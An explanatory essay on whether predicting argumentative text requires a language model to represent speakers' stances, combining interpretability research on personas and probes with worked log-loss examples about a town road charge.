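# Does Predicting Debate Text Require Representing the Positions in It?

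## The argument and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one by training a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict a large body of writing piece by piece. Much of that writing argues for or against something, as in court opinions, editorials, forum threads and school essays. According to one argument, a network cannot predict such text well without internally representing who holds which position, so a model that imitates debates convincingly must also represent what the two sides disagree about. Sceptics answer that a network could predict the text well using only patterns of words.

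Here is an invented passage from a public meeting about charging drivers to enter a town centre, broken off in mid-sentence:

> Ms Okafor tells us the charge will empty the high street. I have run a shop there for twenty years, and I grant that some customers who drive will stay away. But what keeps most people out of the centre today is the

Most readers would continue with "traffic", or perhaps "noise" or "fumes". To do so, they have to work out three things. First, the words are the shopkeeper's, although Ms Okafor's view comes first. Second, the shopkeeper supports the charge, although the shopkeeper never says so and one might expect a shopkeeper to oppose it. Third, the remark about lost customers is a concession, and "But" begins the reply to it. A reader who thought the speaker opposed the charge would be more likely to expect "cost of parking".

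The speaker is the person or voice a passage belongs to, who may differ from the author of the document (a clerk may have written up the meeting). The stance is the side the speaker takes on the question: for, against or neither. The argumentative role is what a passage does in the argument, such as making a claim, giving a reason, objecting, conceding or replying. A position is a stance together with the reasons and further judgements that usually go with it. Someone who knows the shopkeeper's position can guess at both the next word and the next paragraph.

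### Technical terms

Models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In **next-token prediction**, the network receives the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities assigned to the tokens that actually appear in a document gives the probability of the whole document, as *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out in its definitions. Training a network to predict single tokens therefore also trains it to predict entire arguments.

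**Log loss** is the penalty for a prediction, measured in bits. It equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives 3. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all tokens. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) traces the roots of this approach to Claude Shannon's work on the statistics of language in 1948 and 1951.

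A **latent variable** is a property that shapes the text but is not stated in it, so a reader has to infer it. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of the scene "friends in a bar", which makes "beer" and "wine" likelier continuations even when the last few words would fit a three-course menu equally well. The shopkeeper's stance is a latent variable in the same sense.

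**Activations** are the intermediate numbers a network computes as it turns text into a prediction. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model whose workings anyone can inspect, they include a list of 4,096 numbers for each token at each stage of processing. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) uses this model to study what happens inside the network when a prompt asks for a liberal or conservative viewpoint, and its methods are typical of the field.

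A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the activations. For example, Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. They also mention a standing worry that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, such as a difference in vocabulary.

**Steering** means changing the activations along a chosen direction to see how the output changes. In the same study, the researchers built directions from contrasting words, shifted the activations along a direction by a third of the activations' length, and measured how the model's ratings of other words changed.

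A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, while successful steering suggests that the model uses it. From here on, "representation" means an internal state that carries information about something and that the model uses for that information.

A **base model** has been trained only to predict the next token. An **instruction-tuned model** has been trained further to act as an assistant that follows requests. The argument is about what prediction does to a network, so it applies most directly to base models, but Kozlowski and colleagues, like many researchers, used instruction-tuned ones. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) cite evidence that internal features found in a base model usually carry over to its instruction-tuned version, which makes this mismatch less important. They add, however, that some features in the instruction-tuned model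 are new.

### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Speakers' positions shape their words.
2. So a predictor that knows the speaker, the stance and the argumentative role has a lower log loss than one that does not.
3. Training finds gains of that size.
4. Capturing the gain requires representing those variables.
5. These regularities are part of the genre of debate, so a good imitator of the genre has an internal model of the disagreement.

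**Positions shape words.** Hardly anyone would deny premise 1, and it has a standard formal version. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) models communication in two steps: context influences what a speaker means, and the speaker then puts that meaning into words. The context includes who the speaker is and what has already been said in the conversation.

It is less obvious how strong the link is in real debates. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess the party of 3,511 self-declared Republicans and Democrats from their arguments on Debate.org, a site for written debates. They scored the guesses by macro F1, on which random guessing would get 0.5. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 0.647 from a single argument. When the researchers pooled each user's arguments and kept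 only the guesses in which the model reported most confidence, the score rose to 0.750 for debates about politics and, more surprisingly, to 0.742 for debates about religion.

The study goes from words to positions, the reverse of premise 1, but this doesn't weaken the evidence, because if words carry information about the position, the position also carries information about the words. The study does have two other limits. Party is not the same as stance, since a Republican can take either side in a debate about music. The signal in any one argument is also weak, with conventional classifiers scoring up to 0.612 on the same task. So real debaters' words do carry information about their positions, but a few hundred words may not carry much.

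**Knowing the position lowers the loss.** Suppose that people at the meeting are either for or against the charge. The probability of the next token is then a weighted average:

P(token | text) = P(for | text) × P(token | for, text) + P(against | text) × P(token | against, text)

Suppose a supporter would continue the unfinished sentence with "traffic" 40% of the time and an opponent 2% of the time (the figures are invented). A predictor that considers both sides equally likely gives "traffic" a probability of 0.21, for a loss of about 2.25 bits if the word appears. A predictor that gives a 95% probability to the shopkeeper being a supporter gives "traffic" a probability of 0.381, for a loss of about 1.39 bits. The better estimate of the shopkeeper's position reduces the loss on this token by 0.86 bits. On most tokens, such as "the" and "of", it would make almost no difference.

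The word "knows" in premise 2 is loose. The model is given only the text, not the stance, so "knows" has to mean "has inferred from the text so far". The gain is therefore the difference between a predictor that uses the earlier evidence about stance and one that ignores it.

**Training finds such gains.** The classic argument for premise 3 is in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay the independent writer Gwern published in 2020, after OpenAI had announced GPT-3. Gwern describes how a model's loss falls as it learns. A predictor with no knowledge has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies lowers that to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. After that, the patterns get harder to learn and each one lowers the loss by less. Matching "she" to Janelle instead of guessing the pronoun at random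 saves less than 0.02 bits per character on average. Gwern estimates that some other errors add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, such as when a text wanders off into an irrelevant argument where the reader expects the next relevant one.

That last item is very close to what a model of a debate would prevent. Gwern thinks training gets so far because the easy gains run out. Once a network has mastered spelling, it can lower the loss further only by learning harder things. His figures are rough illustrations, not measurements, and he acknowledges that learning the subtle things might take more text than exists, or that a network might keep absorbing surface facts indefinitely. He thinks GPT-3 largely settled these doubts. Perhaps it did for language in general, but a model can improve enormously overall and still miss one particular gain of a ten-thousandth of a bit, so premise 3 needs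 support specific to positions.

**Capturing the gain requires representation.** Most of the dispute is about premise 4. The weighted average above gives the correct probability, but it does not specify how a network must compute it. A network might first infer that the position is "for" and then predict what supporters say. Or it might predict later words directly from earlier ones, having learned that "I grant that" followed by "But" makes certain words more likely, without representing the shopkeeper's side.

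The bar example allows the same two readings. *Generalization Bounds* says it can be modelled either with a latent context or by treating the word "bar" as still relevant much later in the document. The paper uses a latent context for its mathematics, but that doesn't settle whether a trained network uses one too. Someone who holds premise 4 has to show that predicting words directly from other words cannot reach the same loss.

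**The imitator has a model of the disagreement.** Premise 5 is the argument's conclusion. Genre imitation means producing text with the form and content typical of a kind of writing, such as the for-and-against essay. An internal model of disagreement means states inside the network that keep the opposed positions apart and shape what it predicts each side will say. According to premise 5, good genre imitation involves having such a model, though people often treat the two as alternatives, as when someone dismisses a language model's balanced essay as "only" an imitation of balanced essays. In real debates, supporters keep sounding like supporters and replies answer the objections before them, so an imitator that got the headings right but blurred the sides would be a poor one. This step depends on all the earlier premises, especially premise 4, because if a network can copy these regularities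 without representing positions, good imitation proves nothing about what is inside it.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument is familiar, apart from its application to debate. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a strong version of it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". When people wrote the text, that reality includes their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he held that all of these could be deduced from next-token prediction.

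The version that deals with speakers goes back to Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, pictures the training text as the work of many people, each with beliefs and desires, who form an intention to communicate and turn it into words. Only the words reach the model. He makes two claims about what the model does with them:

- **C1:** while predicting the next word, current models sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of other people mentioned in it.
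- **C2:** once inferred, these representations causally affect the prediction, much as a writer's own state of mind affects what the writer puts down.

A probe can test a claim like C1, while testing a claim like C2 requires steering. Together, the two claims amount to representation as defined above.

One of Andreas's examples, which could come from a debate, is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabegas are sentient is that" (his spelling). Few people have ever held this view, and it is presumably false. To continue the text plausibly, a model needs some ability to predict what else someone who held the view would believe. The belief is the imagined author's, and a model can represent it without holding it. Andreas adds that we should not expect a model trained on the writing of people who contradict one another to have a single belief of its own on the question.

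The word "sometimes" in C1 is deliberate. Andreas opens his 2022 paper with an incoherent story generated by a language model. The narrator had never eaten grilled cheese until after their mother died, but two sentences later, she always used to make it. There is no coherent author behind that text. In his section on limitations, Andreas describes the representations found by then as narrow slices, useful for particular tasks. Current models seldom make such crude mistakes, but better output does not by itself show what happens inside them.

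Marks and colleagues, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, stated the general view in an essay published in February 2026. They argue that a base model learns to simulate a great many characters and that later training selects and refines one of these, the assistant. They credit the idea to Andreas among others, but they word it more strongly than he does, writing that predicting how a web forum discussion continues "requires simulating the human participants", including their goals, personalities and writing styles. They support this with the analogy that continuing a worked multiplication requires understanding the method. The experiments they review mostly concern the assistant character, so the claim about people arguing on a forum rests mainly on the analogy.

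### Can, do and must

"Requires" is a stronger claim than "sometimes infer", but it is easy to confuse the two when discussing the subject. The conclusion has three versions that should be distinguished.

The weakest version of the claim is that a network trained only to predict text *can* come to represent positions. A single clear case proves it, even a miniature one, such as the small network that Andreas trained on an invented encyclopedia whose authors disagreed. Even this version refutes the view that learning from text alone rules out such representations.

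A stronger claim is that the models people actually build *do* represent positions when they process real arguments. C1 and C2 are claims of this kind, qualified by "sometimes". Only experiments on real models can settle whether they are true. The answer may differ between models, and between variables within one model. For example, a network could track who is speaking but fail to distinguish a concession from a claim.

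The strongest version of the claim, premise 4, is that any network which predicts debate text well enough *must* represent the positions in it. No number of experiments on particular models can prove this, since the next model might work differently, and one counterexample would disprove it. Sceptics think a predictor could be that counterexample by relying on shallow statistics, meaning regularities of word choice, word order and layout that can be used without tracking who holds which position.

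The argument also depends on what "well enough" means. Gwern claims that only true understanding suffices for "ideal prediction", and no existing model predicts ideally. Andreas also uses the word "must", but only about a "reliable" or an "effective" model, and he limits his claims about the models of his day to "sometimes". So it could be true that a perfect predictor must represent positions, even if no actual model predicts well enough for that requirement to apply. Premise 4 could also be false, because some strange predictor manages without representing anything, while the models in use still represent positions because their training happened to find that solution.

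## Genre imitation and an internal model of disagreement

People who call a model's balanced essay "only" an imitation are usually claiming both that it resembles other essays of its kind and that nothing inside the network represents the two sides. Anyone can check the first claim by reading the essay, but the second needs its own evidence, which the word "only" makes easy to forget.

### Product and process

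Here, a genre means a distribution of texts. For for-and-against essays, this includes, for example, how often they open by defining the question, which reasons appear under which heading, and how often the writer picks a side at the end. A system imitates the genre to the degree that its texts follow the same distribution. Researchers can measure this by computing the system's log loss on essays outside its training data, or by asking readers to pick out its essays from a set of human ones.

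This definition describes only what the system produces, while an internal model of disagreement is part of how the system produces it. Lord Kelvin's tide-predicting machine of the 1870s had separate wheels for the pulls of the moon and the sun. A clerk who copied the table from a similar past month might have made roughly the same forecast. Both the machine and the clerk produce tide tables, and that description is compatible with the machine having a wheel for the moon.

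A network can both imitate a genre and have an internal model of the disagreement in it, as a miniature encyclopedia built by Andreas shows. A third of its imaginary authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed everything in both, contradictions included. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements that its single author believed. The trained network imitated this collection fairly well, with 31% of its own articles fitting the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. It also represented the type of author internally. A probe reading the activations at the fifth token identified the type with 98% accuracy, and when Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of what it generated came from that type's statements. Andreas concedes that real authors do much more than list facts, so the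 experiment shows only that one network can do both.

Berger and Dung (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Mask or Mind?*, a draft paper on how to test language models for agency. They sort accounts of language models partly by interpretation (which description best explains and predicts the behaviour) and partly by mechanism (what happens inside the model). Two accounts can agree on interpretation but differ on mechanism, and Berger and Dung think this is true of different versions of the idea that language models play roles.

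### The role-play account

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say the character believes Paris is the capital of France, or wants to sell a car for more than it is worth, without saying the network believes or wants anything.

They think the network is more like an improviser than an actor with a script, because it does not settle on a role in advance. They also compare it to a player in a game of twenty questions who never chooses an object. The network keeps each answer consistent with its earlier ones, and when the guesser gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the network will sometimes name a different object.

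Roles work the same way on this account. Partway through the shopkeeper's remarks, the speaker could still be a supporter or an opponent, and each sentence shifts the odds. This is the earlier weighted average described in terms of characters, and it also leaves open how a network computes the odds. The regenerated answer rules out a fixed choice of object inside the network, but not a state that keeps several candidates open. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no stance on whether the network represents its characters internally.

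Elsewhere they sound less neutral, writing that the underlying simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own and that with a dialogue agent "it is role-play all the way down". Berger and Dung take this to mean that the mechanism is mere next-token prediction, though they note that the paper could be offering only a way to talk about behaviour. In their view, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024), which asks what follows if a model's behaviour is "merely" role play, leans towards this milder reading. The milder reading also fits the arguments better, because the twenty-questions example doesn't show that a network lacks representations of roles. Marks and colleagues accept much of the same description and add a mechanism in which internal representations of characters drive the output.

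Later critics have mostly attacked a different part of the account, its refusal to credit anyone with a mind. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the systems people talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs, meaning roughly that attributing beliefs to them helps explain and predict what they do. As Berger and Dung report his view, a system that never drops a character realises that character rather than merely playing it. By that test, a network that writes a balanced essay realises neither side, since it drops each position after a few paragraphs.

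Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, go further and defend the view that the characters in conversations with language models have minds. They compare these characters with those in a game of Dungeons and Dragons, where Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum a subservient bard. Crediting the queen with beliefs predicts the game far better than studying Roberta's neurons would, but they deny that the queen has a mind, because the minds of the two players explain everything more simply. They think it is at least plausible that a character in a conversation with a language model does have beliefs of its own. However, they locate that character in the exchange between user and model, not inside the network, so even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the network has an internal model of anyone's position.

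### Four capacities

"Good imitation" covers several levels of skill. In the case of the road charge, they are:

- **Layout:** producing the parts in the usual order, with an introduction, a block of reasons for each side and a conclusion.
- **Labelling:** telling which side a passage belongs to, for example that "deliveries will cost more" belongs to the opponents.
- **Derivation:** working out from a position what reasons its holders would give on a new question. If the council next proposes a tax on office parking, supporters of the road charge will probably say that free spaces draw cars into town.
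- **Reply:** anticipating how one side would answer a particular objection. When an opponent says that nurses on night shifts have no bus home, a supporter might suggest lifting the charge after eight in the evening. A supporter who responded with figures on air quality would be changing the subject.

All four, including reply, are behaviours rather than internal states. They differ in how much an internal model of disagreement would help. A system can reproduce layout without distinguishing the sides, and vocabulary alone may be enough for much of the labelling. With derivation, it starts to matter that a position is more than a stance, because the system has to connect the new question to reasons and judgements that came up elsewhere.

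*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the set of lasting characteristics behind one speaker's texts, such as traits, values and style. This definition fits derivation closely. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but persona and situation together predict the behaviour. The paper describes it as a hypothesis that training on ordinary text teaches networks to simulate such personas.

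The number of these capacities an imitator needs depends on the genre and on how closely people read. Layout will satisfy a reader who skims. A reader who takes in whole paragraphs will notice an argument for the charge among the arguments against it, so the imitator must also keep each block on its own side, which takes at least labelling. It can fill the blocks with familiar reasons when the question is familiar, but it needs derivation when the question is new. If only one essay in twenty is on a new question (an invented figure), a reader who samples at random will seldom catch an imitator that lacks derivation.

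For-and-against essays often present each side in its own block, with neither answering the other, so they contain few replies. Rebuttal speeches and cross-examinations, by contrast, consist largely of answers to particular points. An imitator that couldn't anticipate replies would fail at those genres within a page, even if it got the layout right.

### One author, two positions

In a balanced essay, one author sets out two positions and may hold neither. The voiced position is the one a passage puts forward. The author's stance is the side the author takes, if any. When a supporter of the charge writes "Opponents argue that it will empty the high street", the voiced position is the opposite of the author's stance.

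A predictor that tracked only the author's stance would do badly on such an essay. If the introduction showed that the author favours the charge, it would predict more support for the charge under the heading "Arguments against". One that tracked only the voiced position would do well within each block but go wrong at the conclusion, where the author speaks directly. It would also miss smaller signs of the author's stance, such as the choice to write that supporters "point out" things and opponents "claim" them. To predict the whole essay well, a network has to track both the author's stance and the voiced position, as well as which of them governs the current sentence.

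Andreas's encyclopedia leaves this problem out. Its authors assert what they believe and never report anyone else's view, so an article that mixes the two sets of statements can only come from an author who believes everything. Nothing in such articles would train a network to treat a balanced essay differently. Real text contains quotation, summary and irony, and theories of role-play are often vague about them. Berger and Dung ask whether a network simulates the character, the author, or both when a character in a book speaks. Marks and colleagues compare language models to "actors or authors", but the choice matters for a balanced essay because an actor can play one part at a time, while the essay's author has to handle two positions and a view of both.

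An experiment with historical characters gives some evidence that a network can voice a claim without treating it as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model, speak as 15 characters, including Darwin. They then used probes to measure how true statements looked from the model's activations. The statements included false ones the character would have believed, such as that the ether transmits light waves, and false ones on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

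When the researchers only prompted the model to play a character, it answered questions about its identity in character every time, but its representation of truth changed little. Still, for all 15 characters, the prompt lowered the scores less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for other falsehoods.

So the voiced view affected the activations without replacing the model's usual assessment. What a network treats as true is distinct from both an author's stance and a voiced position, so this result does not quite match the distinction between those two. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may detect something only related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Berger and Dung cite another experiment in which a direction for truth did change with the character.

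### When a template is enough

Pupils have written so many essays on school uniforms that most readers know the usual arguments: uniforms save parents money and reduce bullying, but they are uncomfortable and stifle self-expression. A program with a fixed outline and two lists of stock reasons could write a passable essay. It would need to track little besides the layout, since the heading already shows which side is being argued. A better predictor could still do slightly better on the conclusion, where the pupil gives an opinion, and on the occasional unusual reason.

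Under the definition, even this program has a minimal internal model of disagreement. Some internal state has to track whether the program is under "for" or "against", and that state determines which list it uses. This model is very limited. If asked whether the school should keep bees on its roof, the program would have an outline but nothing to put in it. The example shows that the difference between a template and a model of disagreement is partly one of degree, and depends on how many questions the same internal states can be used for.

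It also shows that premise 5 is too broad. Imitating school essays on uniforms very well may require little beyond knowing their layout, so success at it is almost no evidence of how the imitator handles positions. The premise is much more plausible for rebuttal speeches on unfamiliar questions.

A sceptic can generalise from the school essay. If a simple template explains everything in the output, the claim that the network also has a model of disagreement adds nothing to the explanation, and a sensible investigator drops it. The two explanations are then rivals, even though both could be true, because they are offered to explain the same evidence.

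Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network has a 30% chance of having a model of disagreement and, independently, a 50% chance of having a template good enough for the essay. Suppose also that it writes a good essay exactly when it has at least one of them. Seeing a good essay raises the probability of the model of disagreement from 30% to about 46%. Learning that the network has the template returns that probability to 30%, which cancels the support from the essay but does not lower the probability below where it started.

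The sceptic can use premise 3 to argue for lower confidence in an internal model of disagreement. If training builds whatever reduces the loss, and a template has captured nearly all the available gain, there is little pressure left to build anything richer. The two possibilities are then not independent, and finding the template should make us less confident in the internal model than we were at the start.

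This argument would be strong if the network were trained only on essays about uniforms. Real networks are also trained on court transcripts and forum threads, where a stock list of arguments soon stops being enough to predict the text, and they might apply what they learn there to school essays. But a network that can represent positions might still not do so when a heading and a list are enough. In that case, the template would correctly explain how the network predicts the school essay.

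There is some evidence that a genre can override a named character. The online essay *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* describes ChatGPT reviewing nonexistent films in the voices of characters known for their truthfulness. A faithful simulation of a truthful person would presumably have admitted to not having heard of the films, but the characters reviewed them anyway. The essay argues that predicting typical online text explains this better than simulating the character does. The reviews are weaker evidence that the network represented no speaker at all, since it may have been writing as a typical reviewer, who has normally seen the film.

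The sceptic can also accept that a model's essay is new, word for word, because a template with enough slots produces sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, make a similar point about meaning rather than mechanism. They examine the idea that language models, like photocopiers or printing presses, pass on content without creating it. They show how even novel text might inherit its meaning from the human text behind it, although they go on to raise a separate difficulty for the idea.

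### Compatible, but are both present?

People who think networks represent the positions in a debate sometimes end their argument once they have shown that a network could both imitate the genre and represent the positions. They still need evidence that a particular network actually does both.

The role-play account cannot fill the gap by itself, because it fits almost any output. Berger and Dung complain that it can explain both honesty and deception, depending on which character we suppose the network is playing. Similarly, whichever side a debate passage takes, someone can say that the network is playing a person on that side. Because the account would have fitted the opposite passage equally well, the passage gives it little support.

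Evidence from inside networks is more useful. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that activation directions corresponding to character traits appear in the base model OLMo-3 within the first 0.22% of its training, and remain largely effective for steering the later instruction-tuned version. So next-token prediction can produce internal states that represent what a speaker is like, even early in training. The study covers only four traits, though, and does not cover positions on issues such as a road charge.

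The experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues also show that similar performances can have different causes. They trained Llama further on 300 in-character answers for each character, after which it gave the character's identity about 98% of the time. But the scores of falsehoods the character believed rose by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. A more thorough method raised those scores by 0.124 by training the model on a written account of the character's worldview and then on the character's own reflections.

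The difference also showed when the model was challenged in conversation. The researchers wrote one of the character's false beliefs as the model's own answer, then replied with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by the claim 14% of the time after the lighter training and 62% of the time after the more thorough training. This difference would have been easy to miss in the unchallenged answers. But the challenge was a stock phrase that raised no specific objection, so the test measured persistence more than the ability to answer an objection.

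## How much a writer's position helps to predict the text

The first three premises of the argument depend on how much knowing a speaker's position improves prediction. If it lowered the log loss by only a billionth of a bit per token, positions would still shape words, but nobody would expect a model to learn to use them during training. A small invented example gives an idea of the amounts involved.

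### An invented case

A speaker at the meeting about the road charge is equally likely to support or oppose the scheme. The speaker occasionally has to name the scheme and picks one of two loaded words. Supporters choose "charge" with probability 0.8 and "tax" with probability 0.2, while opponents do the reverse. Each choice depends only on the speaker's stance, and the rest of the speech gives no clue to that stance.

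Call each place where the speaker names the scheme a marked word. A predictor that ignores the earlier text gives "charge" and "tax" a probability of 0.5 each and loses 1 bit per marked word. A predictor that has the stance in advance does better. With a supporter, it loses 0.322 bits when the word is "charge" and 2.322 bits when it is "tax", for an average of

0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits

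Knowing the stance therefore saves 0.278 bits per marked word.

A real predictor has to infer the stance while reading, so on the first marked word it does no better than one that ignores the earlier text. If that word is "charge", the probability that the speaker is a supporter rises to 0.8. The predictor then gives "charge" a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 at the next marked word, where its average loss is 0.904 bits.

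| Predictor | Average loss on 1st marked word | 2nd | 3rd | Total over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the earlier text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Infers the stance while reading | 1 | 0.904 | 0.855 | 73.2 |
| Has the stance in advance | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 72.2 |

Over 100 marked words, the predictor that infers the stance needs only 1 bit more than the one that is given it from the start. About 0.93 of that bit comes from the first ten marked words. If one token in 20 is a marked word, the 100 marked words span 2,000 tokens, and knowing the stance saves about 0.014 bits per token compared with ignoring it.

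### Being told the stance and keeping track of it

The 1-bit limit does not depend on the numbers in the example. A predictor that infers the stance uses a weighted average of the two sides at every token. Over a whole speech, this amounts to giving the text the probability

P(text) = ½ × P(text | for) + ½ × P(text | against)

Neither term can be negative, so their sum is at least half the text's probability given the speaker's actual stance. Halving a probability adds exactly 1 bit to the log loss. So for a speech of any length, a predictor that infers the stance has a total log loss at most 1 bit higher than one that is told the stance in advance.

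If the stances are not equally likely, the ½ is replaced by p, the probability of the speaker's stance, and the limit becomes log₂(1/p) bits. The average of this limit over the possible stances is the entropy of the stance, which measures how uncertain the stance is before anyone speaks. On average, being told the stance in advance saves a predictor that would otherwise infer it at most this many bits. The entropy is 1.58 bits for three equally likely stances, but only 0.47 bits if nine in ten speakers support the scheme.

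The loss from failing to track the stance has no such limit. A predictor that ignores the earlier text loses 0.278 bits more at every marked word than one that has the stance. After n marked words, it is therefore at least 0.278n − 1 bits behind a predictor that infers the stance. That is about 27 bits after 100 marked words and 277 after 1,000. The gap keeps growing as long as the speaker keeps the same stance and the stance keeps affecting word choice.

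A label at the top of a transcript saying which side the speaker is on helps a predictor little if it can work out the side for itself, but keeping track of the side helps it much more. This distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because most researchers measure the value of a label, while premise 2 is about the value of keeping track.

*The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) compares statistical models of research papers by their perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss per token. The model that used the author's name had the lower perplexity when it was given only a few words of the paper. This fits the limit, since the opening of a paper soon provides much of the information that the author's name would have.

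### When the stance is a word count

Bayes' rule shows exactly what the inferring predictor has to remember. The odds that the speaker is a supporter start at 1 to 1. Each "charge" multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "tax" divides them by 4. After c uses of "charge" and t uses of "tax", the odds are

4^(c − t) to 1

If "charge" leads by three, the odds are 64 to 1, whether the count is 3 to 0 or 40 to 37. The predictor therefore needs to track only the lead, which makes the lead a belief state, meaning a summary of the text that is sufficient for predicting the rest.

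In this example, the latent variable and the shallow statistic carry the same information, because the lead and the probability that the speaker is a supporter each determine the other. If someone found either number inside a network, it would be pointless to ask whether the network was tracking the speaker's stance or only counting words.

Something similar works on real politicians. In *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis* (2010), a score based on word counts in speeches by members of the US Congress misclassified the party of 45 speakers, or 8.5%. Evidence also builds up over many speeches, as the example suggests. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) reports 88.6% accuracy for a model that estimated the party from each speech and averaged the estimates for each speaker.

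Researchers who identify anonymous authors use the same arithmetic. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes a method that trains a language model for each candidate author and attributes the text to the author whose model has the lowest perplexity on it. In the invented case, a model of supporters needs 2 fewer bits than a model of opponents to encode each "charge", which corresponds to the factor of 4 in the odds. The survey also describes a system that won contests in English and Greek but did poorly in Dutch. Its creator blamed a large difference in genre between the known and the disputed texts, since words that identify a writer in one genre may not do so in another.

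### Two speakers who disagree

Now suppose a supporter and an opponent take turns, with one marked word in each turn. The predictor is given the fact that the two disagree, but not which of them is the supporter.

A single count of everyone's words is no longer much use. Whenever both speakers have spoken equally often, the lead of "charge" over "tax" has the same distribution whichever of them is the supporter, because their preferences cancel out. The count then gives no information about who is on which side, and the loss on the next marked word is 1 bit again. Applying the single-speaker rule would be even worse. If "charge" were two ahead, that rule would give "charge" a probability of 0.76 when both words were equally likely, for an average loss of 1.24 bits.

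A predictor that keeps a separate count for each speaker regains the full reduction in loss. If "charge" outnumbers the alternative word by a in the first speaker's words and by b in the second's, the odds that the first speaker is the supporter are 4^(a − b) to 1. The total loss over 100 marked words is again about 73.2 bits. If the two speakers might also agree, each one's stance is a separate unknown. Inferring both adds at most 2 bits to the loss, and each further speaker adds at most 1 more.

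The predictor is still only counting, but it must now identify the speaker of each word to update the right count. Separate counts for each speaker are therefore no longer shallow statistics. Identifying the speaker is easy in a transcript with a name before each turn, but much harder in a newspaper report that mixes quotation with paraphrase.

A simpler rule captures part of the gain. When two people alternate strictly, each marked word matches the one from two turns earlier 68% of the time. A predictor that uses only this pattern has an average loss of 0.904 bits per marked word. It achieves about a third of the possible reduction in loss without keeping counts or representing speakers. The rule depends on strict alternation, so it fails when a third person interrupts.

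### What real words and labels are worth

The preferences in the invented example are strong but plausible. For *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. The Democratic copy gave "hero" a 10.36% probability of being the next word after "Dr. Fauci is a", while the Republican copy gave it 2.13%. The ratio is almost five to one, slightly higher than in the example.

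A loaded word such as "hero" can be strong evidence of the speaker's party when it appears, but knowing the party saves little on average because speakers usually say something else. If the two parties are equally likely and we consider only whether the next word is "hero", knowing the party saves about 0.023 bits, a twelfth of the saving at a marked word in the invented case. Including other words, such as "liar", to which the Republican copy gives a probability of 2.96%, would increase the saving.

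Even a whole speech can predict an MP's vote less accurately than party affiliation does. Cao and Drinkall (2024), in *Language Models Learn Metadata*, tried to predict how British MPs voted on a motion, using 33,311 labelled speeches. A rule based only on the parties of the speaker and the MP who proposed the motion was right 80% of the time. A classifier that read the text without the parties was right 75% of the time, or 64% when it was tested on later debates than those it was trained on.

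One marked word in the example gives as much information as a cue that is right 80% of the time. This classifier was right slightly less often than that, even with an entire speech. A better reader would no doubt learn more from the speech, but 100 clearly marked words is a generous assumption.

Other researchers have measured the loss directly by giving a model information about the text or its writer. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation* (2017), six labels for each sentence lowered the perplexity from 24.4 to 23.3, or by about 0.07 bits per token. The texts were single sentences, so the model without labels had little text from which to infer them. In *Learning Dynamic Author Representations with Temporal Language Models* (2019), taking the author into account also improved prediction.

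A writer's earlier posts improve prediction far more. In *Human Language Modeling*, Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022) built a version of GPT-2 that carries a running summary of what a social media user has written before. Its perplexity on new users was 26.1, against 48.5 for ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same data, a difference of 0.89 bits per token. But the ordinary version was trained on messages one at a time, so part of the difference comes simply from having more text to predict from.

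A follow-up, *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models* (Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024), found that giving a model the writer's earlier posts reduced its prediction loss on Facebook posts by about 0.37 bits per token. Versions also trained to predict the writer's age or a personality trait had somewhat higher perplexity than the version that used the earlier posts alone.

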